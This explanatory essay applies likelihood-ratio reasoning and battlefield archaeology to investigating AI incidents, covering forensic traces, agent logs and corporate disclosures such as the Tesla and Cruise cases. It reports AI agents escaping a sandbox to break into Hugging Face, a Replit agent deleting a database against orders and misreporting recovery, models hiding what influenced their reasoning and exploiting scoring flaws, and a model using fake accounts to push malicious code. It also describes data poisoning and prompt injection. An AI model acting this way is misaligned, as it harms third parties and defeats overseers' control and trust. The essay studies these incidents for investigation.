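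Now suppose the database server's own record shows that a member of staff changed the label to "test" on Friday afternoon. If there was an operator error, the chance of finding such an entry is 0.6, since the server may have discarded it. If there was no error, the chance of finding a misleading entry like this is 0.03. The entry is therefore 20 times as likely if there was an operator error, which raises even odds to a probability of about 95%. Adding the seller's statement raises this only to 96%.

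The seller's statement is weak evidence because the seller would probably have made it even if it were false. The seller need not be dishonest, since a sincere seller who always suspects the customer first would produce the same ratio. But the ratio of 1.2 is still more than 1, so an investigator who ignores the statement loses a little information.

A statement from an interested party is much stronger evidence when it goes against that party's interest. In the same example, a seller fails to blame the operator 5% of the time if the operator was at fault and 20% of the time if not. Silence or an admission from the seller therefore divides the odds of operator error by four, which lowers a probability of 50% to 20%. For the same reason, the *Thirty Four*'s praise for Carroll's companies is stronger evidence than its praise for McClellan.

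A witness can also have a stake in one question but not another. Kaywaykla had some reason to remember his people beating the soldiers easily, but little reason to care which cavalry regiment got the credit. His remark about the Tularosa Basin therefore deserves more weight than McClellan's praise of his own officers, although a small child in a fleeing camp may not have seen which troops arrived. Fox notes that histories of the Little Bighorn largely excluded the perspectives of the Native victors, even though Scott found Native testimony more accurate than the army's at several battlefields.

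The same rule applies to missing traces. If the server has no record of a label change, the ratio is 0.4 / 0.97, or about 0.41, and the probability of operator error falls from 50% to 29%. A missing entry is much weaker evidence than a surviving one, because a genuine entry had a good chance of disappearing.

The result depends on figures that an investigator rarely knows exactly. If misleading entries turned up 10% of the time instead of 3%, the server record would have a ratio of 6 instead of 20, and the probability would be about 86%. Writing down the assumed rate at least shows the seller and the wholesaler what they disagree about, and they can then check how often the server produces misleading entries.

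### When two sources are really one

Suppose the assistant's log also shows the real database with a "test" label, and that this evidence has a ratio of 20 as well. If the log and the server record could go wrong only for unrelated reasons, the investigator can multiply the ratios to get 400, which raises the probability to 99.75%. But if the log simply copied the label from the server's record, it would agree with that record whether the record was right or wrong. The log's ratio would then be 1, and the probability would stay at 95%.

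Many real cases lie in between, and the second ratio then has to take the first piece of evidence as given. For example, if the server shows the change, the log might match it 90% of the time when there was an operator error and 45% of the time when there was none. This gives a second ratio of 2 and a combined ratio of 40, or about 98%. The same applies to witnesses. If five employees of the seller each blame the operator, the combined ratio is about 2.4 if they reached that view separately, but still about 1.2 if they all read the same internal summary.

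Hembrillo is a real example. At least eight historians have repeated the story that Carroll's men drank bad water at Malpais Spring, fell ill, and blundered into Victorio's camp while looking for better water. Paul Andrew Hutton repeated it as recently as 2016. The White Sands Missile Range Museum says the story probably began with Cruse's memoir, published 61 years after the battle. Cruse served in McClellan's column and was not with Carroll at the spring. He also had some interest in the story, because a sick and confused battalion would have had more need of rescue by his column.

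Laumbach noticed that none of the other first-hand accounts mention the illness. The omission is most telling in Conline's long account, because illness would have been a useful excuse for anything that went wrong. His company had drunk the same water, and afterwards it rode 37 miles and fought for about two hours. Another lieutenant, Walter Finley, wrote to his mother that he was guarding two wagons full of water barrels for the expedition, and an army table from 1878 had already warned that the water in the area was alkaline. Because different people wrote these three documents for different purposes, they are stronger evidence than eight books that probably depend on one memoir.

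Alison Wylie, a philosopher of archaeology, has written about this kind of independence in detail, including in her book *Thinking from Things*. She points out that archaeologists always need background knowledge, such as how a firing pin marks a cartridge, to turn an object into evidence. She therefore asks for two sorts of independence. The background knowledge should not depend on the conclusion the archaeologist wants to test, and separate lines of evidence should not rely on the same background assumptions, because a single mistake could then distort all of them in the same way.

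The moonlight calculation does not depend on who won the battle, and an error in the astronomy would not also affect the study of firing-pin marks. The evidence from the Henry rifles is a little less secure. Microscopy shows that the same guns were fired in two places, but the conclusion that the Apache were closing in also depends on knowing who held each place, and Laumbach supported that conclusion partly with Hatch's description of the battle. He was right to use the description, but the rifles are therefore not fully independent confirmation of it.

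### Can traces always decide?

In a 2002 article in *Philosophy of Science*, the philosopher Carol Cleland argued that a single past event usually produces many separate effects, and that investigators can often infer the event from a small part of them. A burglar who wipes away the fingerprints may still leave a footprint and a broken lock, and a neighbour may have heard the glass break. Cleland therefore recommends that investigators propose several explanations and look for a "smoking gun", a trace that strongly favours one over the others. Her main example is the extinction of the dinosaurs. A layer of iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust, could have come from an asteroid or from volcanoes. Quartz grains with damage that volcanoes do not normally cause then favoured the asteroid.

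A smoking gun is a trace with a very high likelihood ratio. The lookout's trail of cartridge cases comes close to being one for how he got back to the line, because it would be hard to explain if he had stayed at his post or run back without firing.

Derek Turner, another philosopher of science, objected that the traces an investigator needs may no longer exist. In his 2007 book *Making Prehistory*, he stressed that natural processes destroy information about the past, and that scientists often understand those processes well enough to know that the information is gone. Two explanations can then fit all the surviving evidence. An experimenter can often create new evidence to decide between them, but nobody can change the past to produce more traces.

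In 1865, Cheyenne, Sioux and Arapaho warriors attacked soldiers at a telegraph station at Mud Springs, Nebraska. George Bent, who had a Cheyenne mother and rode with the attackers, wrote that they fired from behind the bank of a creek. Metal detectors found only modern objects below the bank. *Archeological Interpretation of the Frontier Battle at Mud Springs, Nebraska* (Bleed and Scott, 2009) explains that floods may have washed the older objects away or buried them too deep to detect. The lack of older objects is about equally likely whether Bent was right or wrong, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The two sides also disagree about how many Indians died. Bent wrote that none did, while soldiers suggested about 30, though none of them saw a body.

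Cleland and Turner disagree less about how to reason than about how often the surviving evidence is enough, which varies from case to case. Investigators can also easily give up too soon. Turner gave the colour of dinosaurs as an example of something scientists would probably never learn, but in 2010 two teams inferred the colours of feathered dinosaurs from microscopic structures in their fossils that had once held pigment. Turner later revisited the example in print.

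Determining who saved Carroll looks harder. A better survey might show more exactly where each relief force fought, but it would not reveal why Victorio, whom Mexican troops killed that October, decided to withdraw.

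## What traces does an AI incident leave, and who holds them?

The cartridge cases at Hembrillo lay in the ground for more than a century before anyone mapped them. Some traces of an AI incident can also last for years, but others disappear before the system finishes answering a request. Several companies may each hold part of what remains, so an investigator must know what to save first and whom to ask for the rest.

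### From running memory to training data

Investigators of ordinary computers follow an order of volatility, collecting the evidence that will vanish soonest first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a nine-layer version for AI systems. The furniture wholesaler's deleted database can illustrate each layer.

The shortest-lived traces are in the memory of the specialised chips that run the model. While the model generates the command that deletes the database, these chips hold its intermediate calculations, which the next request may overwrite. Investigators can usually recover them only if someone installed recording tools before the incident.

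The context window comes next. It is all the text the model receives at one moment, including the system prompt, the manager's request, the results of earlier steps and any documents the software has looked up. It is the best evidence of what information the assistant had at 18:43, but it is usually lost once the request ends unless the software saves it. Messages in transit between the assistant and its tools are also lost unless something captures them. The working memory of the server running the agent's software lasts a little longer. Specialists can copy it, but their tools are still poor at interpreting the parts that belong to the AI system.

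Logs are the first trace that an investigator arriving after an incident can reasonably hope to find. They are usually easy to copy, so the main question is whether anyone had switched logging on.

The next layer after logs is retrieval stores, which are collections of documents that the software searches for passages to add to the prompt. These stores survive, but their contents change. Suppose a note in the wholesaler's store named the wrong database as the test copy, and an employee corrected it on Monday morning. A copy of the store made that afternoon would show only the corrected note. The seventh layer is the agent's saved tool calls and its memory, meaning the notes it keeps between conversations. The eighth is the model's weights and checkpoints, and the ninth is the training data and the records of how the developer used that data.

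The order is a proposal based on reasoning, not on measurements of how long each trace lasts, and it can change with a system's settings. For example, one company may delete its logs after a day while another keeps them for years.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also point out that the most durable evidence is often the hardest for the victim to reach. Weights and training data may best explain why a model misbehaved, but usually only the developer has them. Durable evidence is easier to reach on a battlefield, where an archaeologist with a permit and a metal detector can find the surviving brass and lead.

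### Three investigators, one incident

Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access. White-box access covers the weights, the training data and the records of how the developer built the model. Grey-box access covers the system around the model, such as prompts, logs, retrieval stores and tool calls. Black-box access covers only the system's inputs and outputs. In practice, access is often less complete, and an investigator may have the logs but not the system prompt.

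Their example is an invented financial advisory firm that uses an AI assistant built on another company's model. Over several weeks the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. An attacker may have planted bad examples in the data for fine-tuning, a later round of training that adapts a model to a particular use. Other possible causes are a false entry in the retrieval store, hidden instructions in a text the assistant read, an update to the model, or weak checks on transactions.

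The firm has grey-box access. It finds that the suspicious entry in the retrieval store does not reproduce the behaviour on its own, and that the transaction checks ran as configured. These findings weaken two of the explanations, but the firm cannot look inside the model to test a third. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the firm's conclusions medium confidence.

The model's provider has white-box access and links the harmful behaviour to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data, with high confidence. An outside regulator starts with only the reported outputs and whatever the provider hands over. It builds a substitute model that imitates the original and uses it to show that the behaviour is systematic. But it cannot tell whether the cause lies in the model or in the text the model received, so it has low confidence in its conclusion.

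The regulator then learns that the provider has already updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that investigators need "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped record that ties a behaviour to the exact model, settings and retrieved documents that produced it. Without this record, the regulator has to assume the model it is testing is the one that caused the harm.

In this example the provider reaches the most confident conclusion and also has the largest stake in it. Its finding is believable partly because it is an admission. If it had reported that its data were clean, neither the firm nor the regulator could have checked. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also caution that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate in large models and hard for others to reproduce, so even the provider's high confidence should be discounted somewhat.

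### A real incident with divided evidence

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models when the agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each company held part of the evidence, and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how long it took to connect the parts. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

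Hugging Face had evidence of the intrusion from its own servers, while OpenAI had the transcripts of what the agents wrote and did. Both companies published reports, but the reports are not fully independent because OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI also asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the events of 7 to 13 July, and gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts. The organisations identified 1,200 agents that had sent 70,000 messages to one another on an improvised message board. They had much better access than the regulator in the invented case, although OpenAI chose the period they examined. Forlini also notes that OpenAI's report left out the prompt it had given the agents. Outside readers therefore cannot judge how far the instructions encouraged the behaviour.

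OpenAI's security team accidentally destroyed one trace when it rebuilt an internal service after heavy agent activity caused an outage in early July. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the rebuild erased messages agents had left there, before the people leading the response knew the message board existed. An archaeologist would call the repair a formation process, like the roadworks at the Little Bighorn. Some evidence of the messages survived elsewhere, since OpenAI could still date the first one to 12 May and quote the agent's reasoning from that time.

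### What one agent leaves on a disk

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied the traces left by a single agent, OpenClaw, under controlled conditions. OpenClaw is a popular open-source assistant that people install on their own computers and instruct through chat apps such as Telegram. It sends their instructions to a model, often on a provider's servers, and carries out the model's tool calls on the user's machine.

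The researchers first read OpenClaw's source code to see where it might store data. Then they installed it on a virtual machine, a simulated computer, and performed one action at a time, such as setting up the agent, sending it a voice message or adding a calendar event. After each action they made an exact copy of the disk and used software to list every file that had been created, deleted, renamed or altered since the previous copy, and every timestamp that had changed. They filtered out the operating system's routine activity, opened the remaining files and checked the contents against what they had typed.

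The procedure resembles a firearms examiner's test shot more than an excavation. The examiner fires a known gun to learn what marks it leaves, and can then recognise those marks on cartridge cases found elsewhere. Similarly, an investigator can use Gruber and Hilgert's catalogue of files to look for the same traces on a computer involved in a real incident.

Most of the traces were in one hidden folder. It held the agent's settings, with backups of earlier versions, and the access keys for its accounts. It also held attachments from the user, text files that described the agent's role and stored its memory, a schedule of automatic tasks with a history of each run, and a transcript of every session.

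The runtime logs, which record the program's internal events, were outside the folder. When OpenClaw starts up, it deletes any that are more than 24 hours old. If the wholesaler's assistant had been OpenClaw, an employee who restarted it on Monday morning to see what was wrong would have deleted Friday's log.

The session transcript would probably have survived. Gruber and Hilgert found transcripts the richest source because they bring together traces that would otherwise be scattered. Each line has its own identifier and that of the line it follows. The transcript contains the user's messages, the model's replies, any reasoning the provider released, and every tool call with its exact arguments. Each tool call and its result share an identifier. An investigator could therefore use one file to follow the wholesaler's case from the manager's request to the deletion command and the database's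 response.

Transcripts can also preserve older versions of other files, because they keep the text that the agent reads or edits with its tools. They miss any changes that a person made directly. Deleting a session does not erase its transcript, because OpenClaw only renames the file and removes it from the index. Transcripts also contain material that the user may never have seen. With some models, OpenClaw leaves the reasoning and the details of tool calls out of the chat, so a manager could be unaware of what the agent was doing.

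OpenClaw's records have two important gaps. OpenClaw does not save the assembled context window, so an investigator has to estimate it from the transcript, the memory files and the settings, some of which may have changed since. It also can save only the reasoning that the provider sends back. Gruber and Hilgert report that for leading models such as Claude and Gemini, this was a summary and an encrypted version, not the full text. The provider therefore controls part of the evidence even when the agent runs on the user's own computer.

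Gruber and Hilgert sort the traces into five groups, which they call planes:

- **Reasoning:** the text the model wrote while working out what to do.
- **Identity and configuration:** what the agent was set up to be and what it had permission to do.
- **Knowledge:** the memory and user details it had accumulated.
- **Communication:** who exchanged messages with it, and through which channels.
- **Actions:** the commands it ran and their effects.

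They checked these groups against published studies of two other systems, the ChatGPT mobile app and AutoGen, Microsoft's software for building teams of agents. Every AI-specific trace in those studies fitted into one of the groups. But for AutoGen, the groups for reasoning and actions were empty, even though its agents do act. The earlier investigators had not treated reasoning or structured records of actions as types of evidence, and newer versions of AutoGen had dropped runtime logging. An empty group may reflect how investigators searched more than what happened, as with the shovel tests at the Little Bighorn.

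The catalogue will go out of date quickly because OpenClaw's developers change the program often. Gruber and Hilgert tested one version on one operating system and examined only the disk, not working memory or network traffic. They also found that repeating an action did not always leave the same traces, although the settings files and folder layout stayed the same.

### What to ask for, and how soon

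Ezell and colleagues recommend that investigators request three kinds of information to test different explanations. Activity logs can reveal a hidden instruction in an email, or show that the agent misread a clear request. System documentation, including a log of changes, can show whether the problem began with an update. Information about tools can reveal a fault outside the model, such as an error message that never reached the agent.

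In the EchoLeak case, investigators would want the malicious email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's reasoning. These records might show which of the possible faults was responsible. Such records often contain private data, so Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in the incident report and keeping complete ones for investigators.

Security incidents require more detailed records, because an attacker may have entered through any part of the system. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to list what a report on a compromised agent should contain. They add every read from and write to the agent's memory, the chain of people and agents who passed on a task, and the identity the agent used for each tool call. They also distinguish the tools an agent could use from those it did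 use. In the wholesaler's case, these records would show whether the assistant deleted the database under the manager's account or its own.

Staeves and colleagues advise investigators to start with ordinary documents such as policies, test results and audits, and to analyse the model itself only as a last resort, because no reliable method for doing so exists yet. They tested their catalogue of evidence on the public file about the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving test car. Of the 30 AI-related items they identified, 26 were documents about how the company designed, tested and managed the system, and the other four were recordings or outputs from the car. This supports asking for documents early, but one car crash is weak evidence for how to investigate agents that write and run commands. If a provider releases nothing else, its usage and billing records may be the only evidence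 available.

The request also has to arrive before the logs expire. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt out of storage.

The EU's AI Act requires logs of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be kept for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the law does not explicitly require these logs to cover tool calls, changes to memory or delegated tasks. They add that six months may be too short if an attacker gradually plants false information in an agent's memory. Amendments have postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

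Keeping all records for longer would help investigators but put users' privacy at greater risk. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information even after a company has disguised or aggregated it. It also warns that a company deploying an AI system may be unable to monitor the context windows its users provide, in which case keeping records for longer would not help with those.

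### What reaches the public

Outsiders depend on public collections of incidents. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched news reports, court records, security advisories and other public sources. They found 602 candidates, merged duplicates and kept 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 2026. Every record has a stable identifier, a link to a source and a word-for-word quotation. The quotation proves that someone made the claim, not that it is true, so the registry is mostly a collection of accounts.

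Each record is labeled as either actual harm or a demonstration that harm was possible. For example, the label is actual harm for a coding agent on the software platform Replit that reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025. EchoLeak is labeled a demonstration because nobody documented any harm to a customer. Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involve actual harm.

Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, 24% involve actual harm. This percentage is not a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident. It also depends heavily on who publishes, and it rises to 31% without the records from a single security research site.

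The registry is especially useful for showing how little public sources reveal. Kumar and colleagues mark a detail as unknown when the source does not mention it, so they do not treat a report that omits safeguards as evidence that there were none. How the safeguards performed is unknown in 390 of the 487 cases. The agent's tool access is unknown in all 487, although it is among the first things Ezell and colleagues would ask for. The team could not retrieve a source for another 52 leads, so it stored them separately and left them out of the statistics.

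Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives them an interest in how serious the problem looks. A second person checked every record but could see the original labels, so the check was not independent.

### How closely do the two kinds of evidence match?

Each of the main kinds of battlefield evidence has a rough counterpart in an AI incident.

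| Battlefield | AI incident | Where the pairing is loose |
|---|---|---|
| A find, such as a cartridge case | A log entry | A cartridge case is a by-product of firing. Software logs only what someone set it up to log. |
| The place and time of a find | The session and the order of calls | Archaeologists usually have to infer the order. A transcript records it, but may omit the context window. |
| The weapon | The model's weights | A gun leaves its own marks on a case. A log entry usually just names the model, and the name may be too general to identify the exact version. |
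| Ground that collectors have stripped | Expired logs | Collectors take what they notice and leave the rest. Automatic deletion removes everything past a certain age, though another company may have a copy. |

The comparison between weapon and weights is the most likely to mislead, because thousands of people can use the same weights at once, while a carbine can be in only one place at a time. Finding the same model name in two logs therefore does not show that a single agent was responsible for both events. To follow one agent through an incident, an investigator needs the identifiers of its sessions and tool calls, just as an archaeologist needs firing-pin marks to follow one carbine across a battlefield.

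## When have developers' accounts proved wrong, and what showed it?

A company can control the best record of an incident and still be wrong about what the record contains, or even whether it exists. In a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla maintained that it had never received a recording that had been on its servers since the night of the crash.

### The missing recording from Key Largo

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot controlling the speed and steering. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. She died and he was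 severely injured.

The car's computer packed its camera footage and other data into a single file, called a "collision snapshot". Tesla can turn such a file into an augmented video showing what the software detected and what path it planned. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded the file to Tesla's servers within moments, and the servers sent back a confirmation. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely do.

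Someone at Tesla probably took "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the company's central database later, according to testimony from its Autopilot team cited by Thadani and Siddiqui. Law360 reported that David Shoemaker, a Tesla software manager, thought the deletion or move was probably accidental but did not know how or why it happened. The two reports are compatible, since a person can delete a file on purpose without knowing that it is evidence.

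About two months after the crash, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. One ran the central screen, and the other was the Autopilot unit that held the snapshot. A technician copied some data to a thumb drive and told the investigator that the data was corrupted. The technician later attested that he had never switched on the Autopilot unit. But Tesla acknowledged that the unit had transmitted data during the visit, and it withdrew his testimony. The transmission was better evidence than the technician's memory, though he may have misremembered.

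### A search that could not have settled the question

The victims' lawyers began asking Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida describes the company's search in her *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). Tesla's system normally indexes each snapshot it receives under the identity number of the car's Autopilot unit. It then unpacks the file, spreads the contents across several servers and indexes them under a second number, which identifies the trip. Tesla's staff looked for both numbers, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot.

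The staff would have found no index entries if the file had never arrived, or if it had arrived and someone had later removed or moved the entries. Like the shovel tests at the Little Bighorn, the search could not distinguish between these possibilities. But Tesla told the court in May 2024 that it had no data beyond what it had already handed over.

The lawyers recovered both computers from the Highway Patrol in August 2024. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it held. This was risky because deleting a file usually only marks its space as free, and the contents stay readable only until the computer writes something else there. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, explained that switching on the unit starts automatic processes, which can include software updates. Any of them might have written over the snapshot.

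The plaintiffs' technical consultant, a self-described hacker known online as greentheonly, strongly opposed the idea. The two sides eventually agreed to let him work from a forensic copy, an exact duplicate of the unit's storage that an examiner can search without changing the original. In October 2024 he found the snapshot within minutes, still marked for deletion, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it moments after the crash.

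The confirmation was more damaging than the snapshot of what the car had recorded, because it contradicted Tesla's explanation for having nothing to hand over. The confirmation survived because the police had kept the computers, where nobody clearing Tesla's servers could delete it. The hacker was working for one side and did not testify, so his account alone would have been open to a charge of bias. But Tesla then found the data on its own servers and admitted having had it from the start.

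It is still unclear how Tesla could have had the data all along if someone had deleted the server copy. The deletion may have removed the central copy or its index entry, while the unpacked contents stayed on other servers.

### What the recording did not prove

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding and trying to destroy the data. They asked Bloom to enter judgment in their favour, or at least to treat it as settled that Autopilot was defective. She refused both in April 2025. She found too little evidence of intent, and attributed the delay to Tesla's "negligent failure" to locate and produce what it had. She ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and testing the data.

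This does not prove that nobody at Tesla acted deliberately. Bloom was applying a demanding standard of proof for severe penalties, and she noted that the plaintiffs had the data three months before trial. One of their lawyers still thought there was "too much going on here" for an accident. Joel Smith, Tesla's lawyer, called the company clumsy and blamed a "perfect storm". The traces show that the file arrived and that Tesla's search missed it, but not whether this was deliberate or accidental.

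Accounts hostile to a developer can also be wrong. Electrek's article on the appeal seems to have merged two lawsuits. It reports that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations over the recovered data, but Bloom had ruled six months earlier and declined to find that Tesla acted wilfully. CleanTechnica (2025) identifies the judge who issued the October order as Michael Robinson of a Florida state court, and an earlier Electrek article treats that dispute, over different Tesla documents, as separate from the Key Largo case.

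Both sides then used the recovered video at trial. It shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At 62 mph a car covers 91 feet a second, so these detections came roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. A hard stop from that speed on a dry road takes about 160 feet, even if the brakes come on at once.

Smith told the jury that the video proved McGee had time to react if he had been watching the road, so Tesla would never have thought of hiding it. The detection distances do not directly support the claim about reaction time, because they show when the software recognised each object, not when a driver could first have seen it. An attentive driver would probably have noticed the flashing light and the signs at the end of the road earlier. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, stressed that the car never warned McGee the road was ending.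 The video also shows the car planning a path straight through the Tahoe.

The driver and Tesla may both have been at fault. Stempel (2025) reported in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* that McGee, the driver, conceded he had not been driving safely but testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% liable. Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of $243 million.

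Tesla called the argument over the data an "irrelevant issue" in its request for a new trial. Bloom upheld the judgment on 20 February 2026, and Tesla appealed. On 9 July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla the same day. So did a coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, according to the Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), which lists the appeal as pending.

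The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data and that he could not extract it from a car that crashed today.

### What Cruise left out

Tesla's lawyers apparently did not know what the company had, whereas many employees at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, knew exactly what had happened.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over, so the car moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet.

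Federal rules required Cruise to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within a day and again after ten days. Both reports described the collision but left out the dragging. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024. In November the US Department of Justice announced that Cruise had admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. The company agreed to a $500,000 fine in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which a company avoids trial if it keeps to the terms.

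Cruise had also hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate its dealings with regulators. The firm's report, published in January 2024, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. Managers had planned to play the full video and let officials draw their own conclusions. But a poor internet connection disrupted playback in some meetings, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had not seen that part of the video and had heard about the dragging from another agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

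Quinn Emanuel blamed poor judgment and a fixation on correcting news stories that wrongly said the Cruise car had caused the first collision. It found the evidence it reviewed did not establish that Cruise's leaders meant to deceive anyone. Because Cruise paid for the investigation, this finding deserves less weight than the count of employees who knew, which is embarrassing to the company. Cruise's later admission to prosecutors goes further, although a company may accept an unflattering description of its conduct to end a criminal case with a light penalty.

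Cruise's first report misled readers because its account ended too early, though an investigator who checked each statement against the video might have found nothing false. To find such omissions, investigators have to start from the traces and check which important events the account leaves out. Conline's accounts of Hembrillo were easier to test because he made specific claims about where his men and his lookout had stood.

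### The agent's own testimony

The AI system involved in an incident can also produce an account of it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database, although he had told it not to make any changes without permission. The agent then wrote that he could not restore the data because Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

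The agent's claim about recovery was easy to check, because the backup either existed or did not. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", which cannot be checked in the same way and is a poor explanation. Stories about people who destroy things by mistake often include panic, so a model trained on human writing is likely to produce the word whatever caused the deletion. It is also unclear why the agent made the false statement about backups. The model may have had no information about the rollback system and produced a plausible answer, though Lemkin described it as lying.

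Researchers can test models' explanations of their own answers more systematically when they know what influenced those answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models each multiple-choice question twice, once normally and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A or an answer hidden in the file's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. The researchers then checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint, correcting for switches that would have happened by chance.

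Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. For hints that involved misconduct, such as information from unauthorised access, the rates were lower, at 20% and 29%. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left out the hint, so a long, detailed explanation was not a sign of a complete one. Both models are now old, and the rates for current models may be quite different.

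In another part of the study, the researchers trained models in environments where exploiting a flaw in the scoring earned a high score. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six environments their reasoning mentioned the exploit less than 2% of the time.

If a model's reasoning mentions a hidden instruction in an email, investigators have a strong reason to look at the email, but the lack of a mention is only weak evidence that the instruction had no influence. Suppose models disclose 25% of the hints they use and never mention hints they did not use. By the likelihood-ratio rule, the lack of a mention then lowers a 50% probability of influence only to about 43%.

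A model can also describe a method that it did not use. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the sum, another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two results. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had evidently learned this explanation from textbooks, separately from learning to add.

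Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable in ways outsiders would not notice. If a developer rewards or penalises the reasoning itself, a model can learn to write reasoning that scores well while still behaving badly. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that training had exposed models' reasoning to this sort of grading. Investigators who read those models' transcripts need to know this, and only the developer could have told them.

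### When developers report against their own interest

The same report contained other disclosures that made Anthropic look worse. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to recent security incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). It also disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run for eleven months on its contractors' chats, which numbered 133 million according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

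Anthropic had little to gain from inventing these failures, so its account is fairly strong evidence that they happened. Alibaba has also reported misbehaviour by an agent its own researchers were training. But disclosure can earn a company a reputation for candour, and readers cannot see what the company left out. Thezvi gives Anthropic credit for voluntarily revealing alarming things, provided it was not holding back anything worse.

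Even a developer that wants to disclose every incident may not know about all of them. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company had found the incidents by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed them in August while gathering files for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January.

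Anthropic then greatly widened the search, to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. One limitation is that this search used one of the company's own models to look for misconduct by the others. Anthropic was probably sincere in its July account, but the account remained incomplete until an outside organisation needed the files.

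Outsiders can also be the first to report an incident. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had acted outside the limits of a security test that the institute was running with internet access. This happened in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one case, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic, the model's developer, published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), alongside a second report from the institute.

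XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed about why newer models behaved better, which might be because of better training or because the models recognised that they were being tested. Unlike the institute, Anthropic knows how it trained the models, but it also has more to gain if better training is the explanation.

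### What a privileged reader could confirm

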